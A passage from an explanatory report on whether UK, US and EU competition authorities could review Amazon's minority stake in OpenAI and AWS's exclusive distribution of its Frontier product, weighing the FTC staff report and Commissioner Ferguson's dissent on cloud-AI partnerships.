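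OpenAI would be much less likely to fall below the CMA's turnover threshold, which rose to £100 million in January 2025 but is only about 1% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue that year. The CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon has material influence over OpenAI, and its guidance treats a stake below 15% as enough only in exceptional cases. OpenAI's dependence on AWS for computing might help make this case exceptional. But Amazon's influence looks considerably weaker than Microsoft's did in March 2025, when the CMA accepted that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft had a far larger financial interest and supplied most of OpenAI's computing at the time.

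The CMA may also have run out of time. It normally has four months to refer a completed deal for a full investigation, counted from completion or from the date the important facts became known, whichever is later. Amazon disclosed its last payment on 31 July, so the four months probably ended around 30 November 2026. The CMA could argue that the period started later, because the companies have kept most of their contracts secret.

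### What exclusive distribution adds

Competition authorities can challenge an exclusive contract even when the supplier and distributor own no shares in each other. They usually ask how much of the market it closes to rivals, how long it lasts and whether customers have good alternatives.

By those tests, AWS's exclusive right looks modest, because it covers only Frontier, which customers can also buy from OpenAI. The right would matter more if Frontier became the standard way for large companies to run their agents. A Google Cloud customer that wanted to buy Frontier through its existing cloud contract would then have to move some of its business to AWS.

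Amazon's shares in OpenAI could make such a contract more worrying, because Amazon would profit from both AWS's sales and OpenAI's higher value when a customer moved. But the profit from the shares is small, since Amazon's 5.9% of an extra $100 million in OpenAI earnings would be less than $6 million.

### Reviews and complaints up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no authority in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to have announced a review of Amazon's investment in OpenAI. The press does not appear to have reported a lawmakers' letter or a formal complaint about it either. A confidential inquiry remains possible.

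*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC began examining OpenAI and Anthropic in September over possible harm to consumers. The same week, Senate Democrats questioned Amazon and three other companies about tax deductions for data centres, according to *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Almazora, 2026). Both inquiries are easy to confuse with an investigation into Amazon's investments in the two labs.

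Regulators have shown more interest in Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Justice Department is asking questions about it, and ten civil society groups have urged European authorities to investigate, according to Bologa. Nvidia is buying the whole company, which gives authorities a much clearer legal basis than a minority stake does.

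### The case for concern and the case against

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it published its staff report, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships could "create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and expose sensitive information. Gail Slater, who formerly led the Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI products through lower prices, bundling or better access to computing. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey argue that market power in AI reduces entry and variety, raises AI prices and lowers wages for displaced workers. Bologa quotes the last two arguments, neither of which is specifically about Amazon and OpenAI.

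The staff report gives these concerns some factual support. The staff read contracts and internal documents that outsiders cannot see, and found that developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud and that some contracts restricted the developers' dealings with other cloud companies. But the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or whether the partnerships had harmed competition.

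Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and soon to be its chairman, objected to the report's section on possible harms. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, he argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He also warned that hasty regulation could strangle the technology or drive it abroad. But he wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers to remove a competitive threat. He objected mainly to the evidence, and a better-documented case might have persuaded him.

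The Amazon deal is itself a good argument against the fear of lock-in. FTC staff described Microsoft in their report as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI now buys from several suppliers, and AWS has only a minority of its contracts. Anthropic has divided $276 billion of commitments among three clouds, with about 40% going to AWS. Long contracts still make it expensive for either developer to leave AWS, but both already use other providers.

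That argument barely addresses the concerns about scarce chips and confidential information, since Amazon could favour one customer or misuse another's plans without controlling either company. To assess these concerns, an authority would need AWS's delivery schedules, its rules for allocating delayed chips and a list of the employees who can see each developer's orders, none of which is public.
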